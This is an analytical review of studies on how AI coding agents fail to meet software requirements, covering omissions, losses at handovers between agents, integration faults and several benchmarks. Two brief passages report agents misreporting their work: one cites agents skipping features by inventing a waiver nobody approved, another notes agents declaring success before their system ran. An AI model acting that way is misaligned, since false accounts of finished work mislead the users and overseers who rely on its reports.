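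The researchers compared three workflows, all built on the open-source coding agent SWE-Agent so that every agent had the same tools. In the first, a single agent writes both the code and the tests, and debugs until the tests pass. In the second, a developer agent writes all the code without testing it, and a tester agent then writes tests from the requirements and repairs the program. The third adds a designer agent, which writes a design document before the developer starts.

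| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, then tester | 45.47% | 53.50% | 49.48% |
| Single agent | 48.46% | 42.97% | 45.72% |
| Designer, developer, then tester | 22.63% | 32.79% | 27.71% |

Completion rates were about the same for projects from 2024 (40%) and early 2025 (42%), so the models probably were not reproducing code from their training data.

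On average, the developer and tester scored higher than the single agent, but the result depended on the model. With Pro, they beat the single agent by 10.5 points, and with Flash, they lost to it by 3. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a single agent gets drawn into local repairs and loses sight of the full list of requirements, because it writes its first test after about 12 steps, compared with 28 in the divided workflow. That does not explain the result with Flash. The tester may instead help because it reads the requirements afresh and can notice a feature the developer missed. The single agent with Pro may also have stopped too soon, as Zeng and colleagues suspect. It wrote an average of 209 lines of code per project, compared with 533 for the single agent with Flash.

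Including a designer did clearer harm, since that workflow came last by at least 10 points with both models. Zeng and colleagues think the developer treated the design as authoritative even where it departed from the requirements, which the developer also had. They did not count the requirements the designs left out, so this remains a hypothesis.

In RealBench, by contrast, detailed diagrams roughly doubled the share of tests passed when models wrote everything at once. Those diagrams described a finished, working program. A design that a model writes in advance can leave things out, and the developer may then leave them out too.

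### Is omission the main failure?

Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro projects. A model proposed a label for each one, and people corrected the labels.

| What was wrong with the software | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| The feature was absent | 32.4% |
| The core logic was wrong | 17.7% |
| The feature depended on something missing or defective | 15.3% |
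| Part of the logic or some edge cases were missing | 11.7% |
| The interface or structure was wrong | 10.4% |
| The feature was a placeholder | 6.4% |
| The output had the wrong format | 6.0% |

They concluded that agents fail mainly through "omission and validation failure" rather than implementation errors. They based this on absent, partial and blocked features, which together make up 65.8% of the total in the table. The remaining 34.1% had incorrect implementations.

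Absent features are the largest single row only because wrong implementations are split across three rows. Features that the agent attempted but got wrong or left partly finished make up 45.8%, while absent features and placeholders together make up 38.8%. The blocked requirements fit neither group, because the obstacle could be an absent feature or a faulty one.

The researchers also traced each failure to a cause, using the record of what the agent did:

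| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| The agent misread or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
| A feature it depended on was wrong | 21.0% |
| The agent built only the ordinary case | 12.5% |
| The agent's tests were too weak to reveal the fault | 5.7% |
| An early architectural decision was wrong | 5.6% |
| The task was technically too hard for the agent | 3.2% |
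| The agent lost track of the requirement over a long run | 1.9% |

Overlooked requirements are the largest single cause, but they account for well under a third of the failures. Zeng and colleagues name overlooked requirements and weak testing together as the primary bottleneck, but weak testing accounts for only 5.7% of failures. Better testing might have caught many of the other failures too, but that wouldn't make weak testing their cause.

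Several figures in the paper's text differ from its tables. The text gives 21.7% for partial implementations, but the table gives 18.1%. The table is probably right, because its categories add up to about 100%, and using 21.7% would bring the total to 103.5%. The text also gives 5.6% as the share of failures caused by technical difficulty. The table lists 3.2% for technical difficulty and 5.6% for architectural mistakes, so the text's figure may come from the wrong row. The text also gives 49.48% as the single agent's result, but the developer and tester achieved it.

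The sample also leans towards the worst workflow. With Pro, the designer workflow left about 28 requirements per project clearly unmet, compared with 22 for the single agent and 16 for the developer and tester. If the sampling was proportional, about 42% of the 1,000 failures came from projects with a designer. The shares could differ for the workflow a user would choose.

Missing code is weak evidence that an agent misunderstood a requirement, although Zeng and colleagues attribute absent and partial features to poor comprehension. An agent may understand a requirement and still stop before reaching it or find an excuse to skip it. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that agents often skipped a feature by claiming that someone had waived it, when the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had not approved one. An auditor who saw only the finished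 code could not tell whether the agent had invented a waiver or overlooked the feature.

Evidence from newer agents also suggests that omission is common but not dominant. *LoLBench* (2026) sorts the failures of 28 agents working on large existing systems by phase of work. Agents often made plans that could not fully satisfy the requirements. In the editing phase, incorrect changes were the largest source of failure for 22 agents, and omitted changes were the largest for the other six. Changing an existing system differs from building one, so these proportions may not apply to new projects.

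### The same agent, three times

Zeng and colleagues also ran each workflow three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer and tester met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one run.

The paper's text does not give the number of requirements the agents met in exactly two runs, but it can be estimated from the averages. The agents met an average of 31.3 requirements per project, or about 1,565 in one run of 50 projects. Over three such runs, they would have met about 890 requirements exactly twice and about 2,200 at least once. Roughly half of the requirements they met in any one run were therefore met in all three.

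This is evidence against the idea that agents miss requirements because they cannot understand or build them, since any requirement met in one run was within their ability at least that time. But some of the variation must come from the judge. A feature that worked in every run could still count as unmet in two of them if one of the judge's three answers was no.

Zeng and colleagues suggest running an agent several times to capture the requirements that only one run meets. Choosing the best of three programs would still give the user only one program's features. Meeting all 2,200 would mean merging three programs with different structures, and the merged parts might not work together.

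### How requirements get lost between agents

Several systems imitate a software company, with agents acting as product manager, architect and programmer. Each agent writes a document for the next, and these documents shorten and rephrase the user's requirements. If a document omits a clause and the next agent works from that document alone, that agent and those after it have no record of the clause.

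*RTADev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sticker editor whose user wants to make stickers larger and smaller. The project manager agent writes that the relevant file should "adjust the sticker to a suitable size". The programmer agent then fixes the size at 300 by 300. Its code matches the project manager's description, but the user cannot resize the stickers.

E2EDev includes an example from real output, a calculator that had to keep only the last operator if the user pressed several in a row. In the Self-Collaboration system, the analyst's plan included consecutive operator clicks, and the finished calculator handled them correctly. In another system, ChatDev, the description of the same function covered only appending the clicked operator to the display, and the calculator failed the test.

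For a broader picture, Liu, Huang and colleagues had experts inspect 360 generated projects, ten for each combination of six models and six methods. (The appendix describes a division of labour that adds up to only 300.) The inspectors used four labels:

- A missing requirement has no implementation at all.
- A misaligned requirement has one that departs from what the user specified.
- A detail mismatch is a smaller error in a feature that mostly works.
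- Code inconsistency covers missing, conflicting or empty functions behind an interface that looks intact.

These are the counts for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Method | Missing | Misaligned | Detail mismatch | Code inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no agents | 3 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 1 | 13 | 18 | 2 |
| Self-Collaboration (team) | 0 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
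| MapCoder (team) | 0 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| ChatDev (team) | 0 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| MetaGPT (team) | 15 | 0 | 3 | 36 |

Across GPT-4o and two larger Qwen models, Liu, Huang and colleagues found the most missing requirements with the single prompt and with ChatDev. They attribute this to the information available to the coder. In ChatDev, one agent analyses the requirements, but the coding agent gets only high-level guidance from an "executive officer" agent.

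The explanation is plausible but does not fit all of their evidence. The single prompt contained every requirement in full, but omissions still occurred. Liu, Huang and colleagues also credit ChatDev with repeating the original requirements in its prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a coding agent that never received them. With GPT-4o-mini and the smallest Qwen model, the inspectors found no missing requirements in ChatDev's projects.

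The agent teams did reduce misaligned requirements. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute this to having an agent work out the page's main parts and logic before coding starts, which keeps the coder close to the requested structure. But the teams made more detail mismatches, because each handover tended to preserve the broad function and drop the fine constraints, as with the calculator. MapCoder also caused problems by showing its coder irrelevant examples from other projects, which for the calculator were a to-do list, a weather app and a quiz. With the smallest Qwen model, 44 of MapCoder's 46 errors were code inconsistencies.

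MetaGPT had the worst results, meeting at most 5.4% of requirements with any model. Its product manager agent kept rewriting and compressing the requirements, and its programmer agent often ignored the architect's file structure. Mismatched names may again explain part of the low score. On short exercises, nearly 30% of MetaGPT's answers with GPT-4o did not use the required function name. E2EDev's scripts find page elements by the labels in the specification, so a page built from rewritten requirements that had lost those labels would fail the test even if it worked.

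The overall scores give little reason to prefer teams. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the most recent model in the study, GPT-Engineer met 53.75% of requirements, the single prompt 48.69% and ChatDev 44.73%. ChatDev, which uses a team of agents, cost nearly twelve times as much as the single prompt.

E2EDev also suggests that omissions depend on how many requirements a project has. With GPT-4o-mini, and excluding MetaGPT, 4 of the 166 errors were missing requirements and 110 were detail mismatches. In E2EDevBench, about a third of the failures were missing features. E2EDev's projects had about five requirements each, averaging 64 words, while the E2EDevBench projects that the students assessed had about 55. A requirement seems easier to miss among 55 than among five, although the two studies also differed in their models, methods and kinds of software.

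### Checking each handover

Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to stop the losses by having every earlier agent check each new document or piece of code against its own work. If any agent reports a problem, those that reported one discuss it and the responsible agent tries again, for up to three rounds. They tested this on 120 small applications with 882 listed functions, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. Their system implemented 63.8% of the functions, compared with 41.0% for ChatDev, 37.2% for a single prompt and 34.7% for MetaGPT. It used about 36 times as many tokens as the single prompt.

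They then switched off some of the checks on a subset of 60 tasks:

| Checks in use | Functions implemented |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Architecture and plan | 49.1% |
| Architecture and code | 55.6% |
| Plan and code | 60.7% |
| All three | 71.7% |

Each check helped, and the check on the finished code helped most. This supports the view that requirements get lost at handovers, but an agent whose code fails the check also gets another attempt at writing it, and extra attempts might raise the score even without any comparison of documents. A control group with the same number of rewrites and no checks would have separated the two effects. Liu, Wang and colleagues also counted fewer misunderstandings in their own system, but they counted them with that system's own checking procedure.

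Their results also show that searching for placeholders misses many unimplemented functions. With the single prompt, 89% of the programs contained no common markers such as `pass` or "TODO", yet the programs implemented only 37% of the listed functions.

Requirements can also disappear when an agent takes over a long-running project. In *Take It From Here* (2026), six combinations of agent and model had to work out the current requirements from a project's history and then implement them. None produced a fully correct list, and they could drop earlier constraints that still applied when updating it. On average, they made a complete delivery in 5% to 8% of cases, depending on the experimental condition. The projects usually still built and their existing features still worked, so a user checking only for breakage would have seen little wrong.

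### Audits of models from 2026

The models in E2EDevBench date from 2025, and most of those in E2EDev from 2024. JoyFrontBench, published in November 2026, tests five newer models. To build it, Qiao and colleagues interviewed more than 30 practitioners at the Chinese retailer JD.com and turned their needs into 100 web applications with 764 tasks and 2,596 criteria. The main test uses 70 of these applications. The specifications are in Chinese, and the applications run in a browser with invented data, so they don't need a server or a database.

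The researchers fixed the acceptance rule before the agents started. Some tasks are core because the user's main goal depends on them, and some criteria within a core task are mandatory. A core task passes only if it meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes. GPT-5.5 judged each application by operating it in a browser, and attached evidence to each verdict. A separate program rejected verdicts without suitable evidence.

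These are the results with OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, over three runs per application:

| Model | Average task score | Applications that succeeded | Applications with mixed results over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.8% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
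| Mean | 87.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |

The agents completed most of each application, but about half of the applications failed at something essential. The success rate depends on the threshold for success. On the 30 applications outside the main test, the mean success rate was 50.9% at the original threshold of 80%, 58.2% at 75% and 44.9% at 90%. The framework also affected the rankings, as GLM-5.3 came last with OpenHands but second with OpenCode.

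Qiao and colleagues examined the failures on those 30 applications. In 54.4% of the failed runs, the only problem in the core tasks was a failed mandatory criterion. In 28.6%, the run met the mandatory criteria but scored below 80% on a core task, and 17.1% had both problems. Nearly a third of the failed runs had a task score of at least 90%.

One of these was a personal finance dashboard that scored 90.5%. When the user entered a transfer of −5, the program silently removed the minus sign and asked the user to confirm a payment of $5. After a valid transfer, the list of transactions changed but the budget did not. This problem recurred across runs, with 13 of the 15 reports on this application recording some failure to update all its views after a transaction. In another application, 13 of 15 reports found that restoring a field to its template value made the displayed value look right but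 did not make the field follow the template again, as it should have.

These features exist and respond to clicks, so the faults resemble E2EDevBench's cases of wrong or partial logic more than its cases of missing features. JoyFrontBench does not count missing features separately. Its closest measure, a score for whether the required pages, controls and other parts are present, averaged 88.4%. Current models evidently still leave out some required parts, but the study cannot show how much of the failure rate this explains.

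The older repeated runs also gave mixed results. In nearly half of cases on average, a model succeeded at an application in some runs and failed at it in others. As before, this includes variation in the judge as well as the agent.

Agent-built games can also pass most behavioural checks without fully meeting their specifications. In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 47 browser games and used scripts to check the required behaviour. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the highest average pass rate on these checks was 93.2%, but no combination fully satisfied more than 26 of the 47 specifications. Fully satisfying a specification also required passing searches of the source code for required patterns, so a game could fall short and still play correctly.

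Agents did far worse when the required product was itself an AI agent. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) set ten such tasks, with two example cases for the builder and six hidden ones for grading. The hidden cases covered requirements that were in the specification but not in the examples. The best builder averaged 19.1 out of 100. Builders that scored at least 90 on the visible examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

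Some of those deliveries, built by models from 2026, lacked core functions. They had what Wang, Qian and colleagues call hollow runtimes, code that looks complete but does no work when it runs. The low scores partly reflect strict grading, since a delivery that did not start or produced unreadable output received zero. The builders also had to meet requirements for which they had no example, as developers working for real customers usually do.

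## Testing whether the parts work together

A feature may fail to meet its requirement because another part of the program is missing or defective. This was true of 15.3% of the unmet requirements in E2EDevBench. Sometimes every part works on its own, but the connection between two of them is faulty.

When two components connect, they must agree on names, data format, configuration and order of calls. A test of one component alone cannot check this agreement, because the other component is absent. Ten components that pass data along a chain have nine connections, which gives 36 places for a mismatch. If every component connects to every other, there are 45 connections.

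### Two components that pass their own tests

Suppose the library's lending service has a loans component that produces records and a reminders component that consumes them:

```python
# loans.py
def export_loan(loan):
    return {"title": loan.title, "email": loan.email,
            "due_date": loan.due.isoformat()}

def test_export_loan():
    loan = Loan("Emma", "ana@example.org", date(2026, 12, 1))
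    assert export_loan(loan)["due_date"] == "2026-12-01"

# reminders.py
def is_overdue(record, today):
    due = record.get("due")
    return due is not None and due < today

def test_is_overdue():
    record = {"due": date(2026, 12, 1)}
    assert is_overdue(record, date(2026, 12, 5))
```

Both tests pass, but in the assembled service `is_overdue` looks for a field called `due`, finds none and treats every loan as not overdue. Nobody gets a reminder, and no error appears. Once the name is corrected, Python stops with an error because the loans component sends the date as text and the reminders component compares it with a date object. The test of `is_overdue` missed both problems because it used an invented record instead of a real one.

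A test that exports a real loan and passes the result to `is_overdue` would catch both mismatches, but it would miss errors in configuration and in the order in which the parts run. For example, the emailer might read the mail server's address from a setting that no file defines. The nightly job might run before the service has recorded the day's returns, and so send reminders for books that have already been returned. These errors appear only when the whole service runs with its real settings and schedule.

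### Comparing the two sides without running them

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, look for mismatches by analysing a repository's files without running them. Their program turns the repository into eight graphs (sets of items with links between them). The graphs record imports between files, calls between functions, the outside packages the project uses, the fields in each data record (its schema), the settings the project declares, the files the code opens, the paths through each function, and the web addresses (routes) a server answers. For example, the circular import in RealBench would appear as a loop in the import graph.

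The program then checks rules that a consistent repository must obey. One rule covers a producer P that sends data to a consumer C:

schema(P.output) ⊇ schema(C.input)

Every field the consumer reads must be among the fields the producer supplies, with a matching type. The lending service breaks this rule because the consumer reads `due`, but the producer supplies only `title`, `email` and `due_date`. The published detector for the rule compares only field names, so it would miss a mismatch between text and a date. It also takes the fields from formal declarations, which the plain dictionaries in the example don't have.

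Another rule covers settings. Let A be the settings the code cannot do without, and D the settings the project declares:

∀k ∈ A: k ∈ D

Every setting the code needs must have a declaration somewhere in the project. The detector for this rule works in four steps:

1. It collects every place where the code reads a setting in a way that assumes it exists, such as `os.environ["MAIL_HOST"]` in Python.
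2. It drops the places with a safeguard, such as a default value or a check that the setting exists.
3. It lists the settings declared in the project's configuration files.
4. It reports each remaining place whose setting is not on the list, with the file and line.

Mothukuri and Parizi describe each finding as a crash that will happen if the setting is absent. But the detector can't establish whether the setting will be absent, because developers often keep passwords and keys out of the repository and enter them on the hosting service. One published example, a web application with four undeclared settings, including a secret key for its database service, may have worked for its developer. The detector can also miss a setting that is absent, because it accepts a declaration in `.env.example`, which is usually only a template.

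### What the detectors found

In the main experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, made 336 attempts at 60 tasks in ten established open-source projects. The tasks came from the projects' accepted changes and closed problem reports. Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the detectors on 43 public repositories built with AI tools.

| Fault | 336 attempts | Also caught by standard checks | 43 public repositories |
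|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file, return value or data field | 29 | 2 | 270 |
| Mismatch between files | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Undeclared setting | 12 | 0 | 148 |
| Missing or undeclared package | 3 | 0 | 474 |
| Call that does not fit any existing function | 3 | 0 | 177 |
| Name that refers to nothing | 2 | 0 | 62 |
| Faulty control flow, such as unreachable code | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Missing login check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
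| Total | 67 | 2 | 1,152 |

The type checkers, tests, security scanners and a search for suspicious text patterns missed 65 of the 67 faults. The type checkers caught the other two, and the tests caught none.

This is good evidence that the usual automatic checks miss many connection faults, but the 97% figure depends on which checks were run and what was counted as a fault. None of the four standard checks started the assembled application. Starting it would have exposed some of the undeclared settings at once. Mothukuri and Parizi do not describe the tests, and a project's existing tests would be unlikely to cover a new feature. Not all 67 faults are connection faults, since the largest group includes functions that fail to return a value. The researchers confirmed 20 of the faults by hand. For the other 47, they rely on the detectors, which they refined until no known false alarms remained.

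The 67 faults came from 42 attempts, or 12.5% of attempts. Tasks that cut across the whole project had the highest reported incidence, 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for single-file changes. These percentages match 25 faults in 56 attempts and 27 in 168, so they are apparently faults per attempt, not the share of attempts with a fault.

The models produced more faults when they were given more context. They produced 8 faults per 100 attempts when they saw only the task description, and 33 when they also saw ten files retrieved for their similarity to the task. With the files that the task involved, the rate was 25, and there were no undeclared settings. A model that sees little of a project may write self-contained code, which has fewer connections to get wrong. The comparison is slightly uneven, because GPT-4o attempted 24 of the tasks only with the two shorter prompts and Claude did not attempt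 them at all.

The public repositories had far more findings, spread across 35 of the 43, but the total is harder to interpret. The researchers don't report checking these findings by hand. The package detector relies on a package having the same name in the code and in the public registry, but some popular packages have different names. One missing package can also produce several findings, because the program passes its name to the detectors for unknown names and calls. The paper lists two repositories, with 11 and 92 findings, as the two highest. That cannot be right, because the 35 repositories could then have had at most 92 + 34 × 11 = 466 findings, fewer than the reported total.

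### Business systems that never ran

A more direct approach is to start the finished system and use it. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 business systems from an empty folder, including a customer database, a discussion forum and an online shop. Each system needed several components, typically a user interface, a server, a database and a set of user permissions. The specifications averaged 4,363 lines, and a separate file clarified ambiguous points. The agents' environment had the database already running, and they had up to 500 steps and three hours. To confirm that the tasks were possible, the researchers ran the original open-source products in the same environment and required them to pass the checks.

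The benchmark has 5,370 checks, arranged by dependency. For the forum, the evaluator creates an administrator, then a topic, then a reply to that topic. It also checks the database to confirm that the reply has raised the topic's post count to two. If a check fails, the evaluator skips every check that depends on it and awards no points for those skipped. A project with a broken login can therefore lose most of its score, even if the features behind the login work.

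Eight models from 2026 ran in two agent frameworks, OpenHands and Claude Code. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, earned 20.68% of the points. The average score was 11.64% in Claude Code and 9.26% in OpenHands.

Ren and colleagues then sorted 480 "capability units" by where the work failed. They do not define the term, but a unit is probably one attempt at one project, because two frameworks, eight models and 30 projects make 480 combinations.

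| State of the system | Share |
|---|---|
| Never ran stably | 63.5% |
| Responded, but lacked reliable foundations such as database tables or logins | 32.1% |
| Ran, with incomplete business logic as the main problem | 3.8% |
| Worked except in one area | 0.6% |
| Complete, with each layer checked before the next | 0% |

The systems that never ran stably had conflicting packages, wrong ports or folders, faulty service settings, or broken database setup scripts. Some agents declared success before the system was running. GPT-5.4 in OpenHands stopped after an average of 36 steps and about seven minutes.

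Ren and colleagues conclude that most failures occur before agents reach the deeper business logic, but it would be safer to say that most occur before the checks can reach it. An agent may have written all the rules for moderating a forum, but if the server does not start, no test through the forum's web address can show this. The classification records the earliest serious breakdown, so it does not show how much of the remaining code was right.

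The scores by area also don't match the overall score well. For Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, they range from 2.66% for general quality to 22.76% for deployment. Averaging the six areas' scores, weighted by points, gives about 9%, less than half the overall score. The overall score counts each project equally, which may explain part of the gap.

### Python projects that ran and then failed

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*. Their benchmark, RAL-Bench, has 38 tasks based on popular Python projects, such as a tool for converting text to web pages and a library for scheduling jobs. Sixteen models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote each repository in a single answer, without running the code. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 43.86% of the functional tests.

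The researchers examined 446 generated repositories and assigned one main cause to each failed case. In 17.2% of the cases, the code could not be built, imported or tested. The other 82.8% failed later, either by behaving wrongly or by crashing, hanging or timing out. The paper's text does not give separate figures for these two groups.

A repair experiment supports the finding that missing packages were not the main obstacle. GPT-5.2 passed 41.8% of the functional tests without repairs and 40.2% after an automatic step patched missing packages and build files.

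Connection faults occurred both before and after programs started running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a repository that tried to import a missing part of itself, so the tests could not start. GPT-4o wrote a mapping library whose objects lacked the `add_to` method for attaching them to a map, so the library started and then crashed. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure of non-functional quality, but it could equally count as a missing function or an integration failure. The 82.8% therefore shows when programs failed, but is little evidence of whether their parts fitted together.

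### Why the two results differ

| | SaaSBench | RAL-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Business system with several components | Python library or tool |
| Builder | Agent that can run and repair its work | Model that gives one answer |
| Models | Eight from 2026 | Sixteen, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Help with the structure | Long specification and a running database | Short requirement and the expected layout of modules |
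| What has to start | A server with its tables, accounts and other services | The Python code itself |
| Rule for classifying a failure | Where the work broke down | One main cause per failed case |
| Never ran properly | 63.5% | 17.2% |

SaaSBench found more failures at the start, even though it tested newer models and let them run their code, which should have led to fewer. A difference in models therefore can't explain the higher number.

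The benchmarks' classification rules explain some of the difference. SaaSBench's "never ran stably" category includes systems that started and then failed under basic requests, some of which RAL-Bench would probably class as later crashes and timeouts. RAL-Bench would also count systems that responded but lacked proper foundations as later failures. Ren and colleagues count both groups as early failures, which gives their total of over 95%, but RAL-Bench has no comparable total. Under both sets of rules, earlier faults also hide later ones, because wrong behaviour cannot be observed in a program that does not start.

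The biggest difference is probably the task. A Python library is ready once Python can import it. A business system needs a database with the right tables, a server that can reach it, a user interface built for that server, and accounts that can log in. One wrong setting can stop the whole system from working. RAL-Bench also removed a common source of early failure by telling the models which modules the tests expected. On one project, a library for hiding messages in images, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.17 to 0.67.

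JoyFrontBench fits this explanation. Its web applications needed no server or database, and agents with models from 2026 completed most of each one.

### Stricter tests for services that do run

*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that shares several models with SaaSBench, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Agents had to build 56 web services in Python, without user interfaces, from a description of the required behaviour and a contract in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists every operation with its inputs and outputs. The services averaged about 42 operations. The evaluator built and started each service, then tested it only through web requests. A service succeeded only if it passed every test.

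On the original 7,250 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got 33 of the 56 services fully right, so those 33 must have started and kept running. The model could evidently build and start services that were smaller than those in SaaSBench and had an exact contract, although it earned only about a fifth of the points in SaaSBench. The agent software also differed, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

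The researchers then added 640 tests, or about 11 per service, and the success rates fell sharply:

| Model | Services correct on the original tests | Services correct on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 (55.4%) | 16 (28.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 (58.9%) | 10 (17.9%) |

No other model passed all the tests on more than three services. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on two, and on seven when it could check during development whether its service would pass, though it wasn't told which tests it had failed.

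Guo and colleagues chose the new tests to be hard. A model proposed tests and ran them on a reference service that another model had written. They kept a test only if the reference service failed it and a reviewing model confirmed that the specification required the behaviour. The reviewer rejected 113 candidates. For example, if the specification did not say how the service should respond to a request to delete something that did not exist, a test could not require one particular response. The final tests therefore focus on mistakes that language models make, and 640 ordinary tests would probably have lowered the scores less. But the specification required the behaviour they check, so failing them is a requirement error.

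Just over half of the new tests concern permissions and input validation, but a larger share than in the original set check effects across operations. Tests of stored state make up 2.4% of the original set and 19.7% of the additions, and tests of side effects make up 9.8% and 18.8%. In the lending service, returning a book should close the loan, make the book available to the next reader and cancel any reminder. A return function might report success after only closing the loan. A test that checks only the function's response would pass, but a test that then tries to lend the book to another reader would fail.

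The largest category of failures across the models was input validation, such as accepting a value that the contract forbids, which usually involves a single component rather than a connection between components. The results therefore support the modest claim that models often miss effects that one operation should have on another, even when the service runs and its individual operations mostly work.

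### Failing to use code that already exists

A builder can also leave parts unconnected by ignoring code already in the project. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) describes a system that adds functions to a program when users request them. It first turns a request such as "I want to discover people to connect with" into a fuller specification, then writes tests and code. Using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the system handled each of 72 requests four times, across 18 small Python projects. An LLM judge accepted 257 of the 288 results.

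Fahim and Ferrari traced the other 31:

| Main fault in the code | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did not use the project's existing classes | 7 |
| Did not call functions generated earlier | 7 |
| Left out required operations | 5 |
| Contained only imports and empty functions | 3 |
| Called functions that did not exist | 3 |
| Stopped after the first steps | 2 |
| Used a wrong function name or wrong parameters | 2 |
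| Calculated the wrong quantity | 2 |

In 14 of the 31 cases (45%), the model failed to use existing classes or functions. Another three cases involved empty functions. Fahim and Ferrari conclude that the model had more trouble fitting its code into the existing program than understanding what to build.

The system also succeeded less often when a new function had to build on previously generated ones (75.0% of runs) than when it had to fit into the classes of an existing project (93.8%). The first group had only three projects, so the difference may partly reflect those particular tasks.

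The 45% is uncertain because in five of the 31 cases the code worked and the judge was wrong, yet the table still assigns these cases a fault. The seven cases of uncalled functions were all genuine failures. Depending on how many of the five misjudged cases were counted in the 45%, the share among the 26 genuine failures is between 35% and 54%. One researcher classified the cases, which all came from small additions by a single model.

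Ignoring existing code also isn't always a requirement error. If the lending service's monthly report uses its own code to find overdue books and does so correctly, the library gets the right report. But the report and the nightly emails will disagree if someone later changes the loan period in the code for only one of them. Some tasks in ReqEvolve explicitly tested whether new functions would build on earlier ones, so a duplicate could fail there even if its output was right.

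### Interface faults in software written by people

Human programmers have the same difficulty. Perry and Evangelist analysed faults in a large software system, in work that began in the 1980s and continued in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. They attributed 68% of the faults to interfaces, according to *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992). *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) reported a figure of 39% for a medium-sized satellite project, where interface faults were still the largest class.

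Nakajo's 1991 study of four products found that misunderstood hardware or software interfaces led to two major patterns of error. It Will Never Work in Theory's summary, *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), lists two other common sources of error: misconceptions about what the system should do and about what a module should do.

These figures suggest that connection faults are not unique to language models. The 45% in ReqEvolve lies between the two human figures, but this does not show whether models make more of these faults than people do, because each percentage is a share of the faults in one study. A team that makes few other mistakes can have a high share of interface faults even if it makes few of those too. The shares also depend on what counts as an interface fault, and Perry and Stieg note that some earlier researchers defined the term much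 more narrowly.

The studies of human-written software also counted faults at a different stage. Perry and Stieg surveyed one release of a system with over a million lines of code at AT&T. Between three and fifteen colleagues reviewed each design, a smaller group reviewed the code, and developers tested individual units before anyone began formally recording faults. These steps would have removed many simple mistakes within single components. RAL-Bench, by contrast, classified the failures of first drafts that nobody had reviewed or repaired. The AT&T data are also weakened by missing and late responses, as about a third of the questionnaires never came back and some developers answered up to nine months after fixing the fault.

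Testing the whole system revealed more of AT&T's requirement, design and coding faults than any other stage, and testing isolated portions came second. Perry and Stieg caution that people also looked hardest for faults during the system test, so the ranking partly reflects effort.

Lutz's 1993 study of spacecraft software is often cited on requirement errors. It covered 87 safety-related errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing, as summarised in The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017). Lutz found that these errors arose most often from requirements, but in many cases the written specification itself differed from what the spacecraft needed. A program could follow such a specification exactly and still be unsafe. Lutz's figures have no direct equivalent in the benchmarks for language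 models, where the specification is taken as correct and an error is a failure to follow it.

None of these studies made a fair comparison between people and models, which would give both the same specification, time and opportunities to test, then run the same checks on the assembled programs. The evidence from human projects is more useful as a guide to how to test software. AT&T required a release to pass tests of its isolated parts and also to go through testing as a whole system, under simulated load and in live use at a friendly site.

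## Experiments that change the specification

If an agent leaves out the library's overdue emails, the specification may be the cause. It may contain more requirements than the model can satisfy at once, or the sentence about emails may be surrounded by pages of other text. The library may have forgotten to mention the emails, or asked for them only after the agent had built everything else. These explanations are easy to confuse because the conditions occur together. For example, a long specification has more requirements and also more text around each one. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need experiments that change one condition and hold the others constant.

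### What independence predicts

A model that meets each requirement independently with probability *p* meets all *n* of them with probability

P(all *n* met) = *p*ⁿ

If a model meets each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of meeting every requirement falls below half at 35 requirements. To meet all 50 nine times out of ten, the model would have to meet each one 99.8% of the time.

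The formula assumes that *p* stays the same however many requirements there are, and that failures are independent. It is too optimistic if *p* falls as requirements accumulate, and too pessimistic if failures cluster in the same few projects.

### Style rules in short programs

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on code in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models 500 short Python exercises, each with one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, a limit on the length of names, and a required copy of the MIT licence notice. A program checked every rule. The researchers then multiplied the success rates of the individual rules to try to predict how often an answer would follow all of them.

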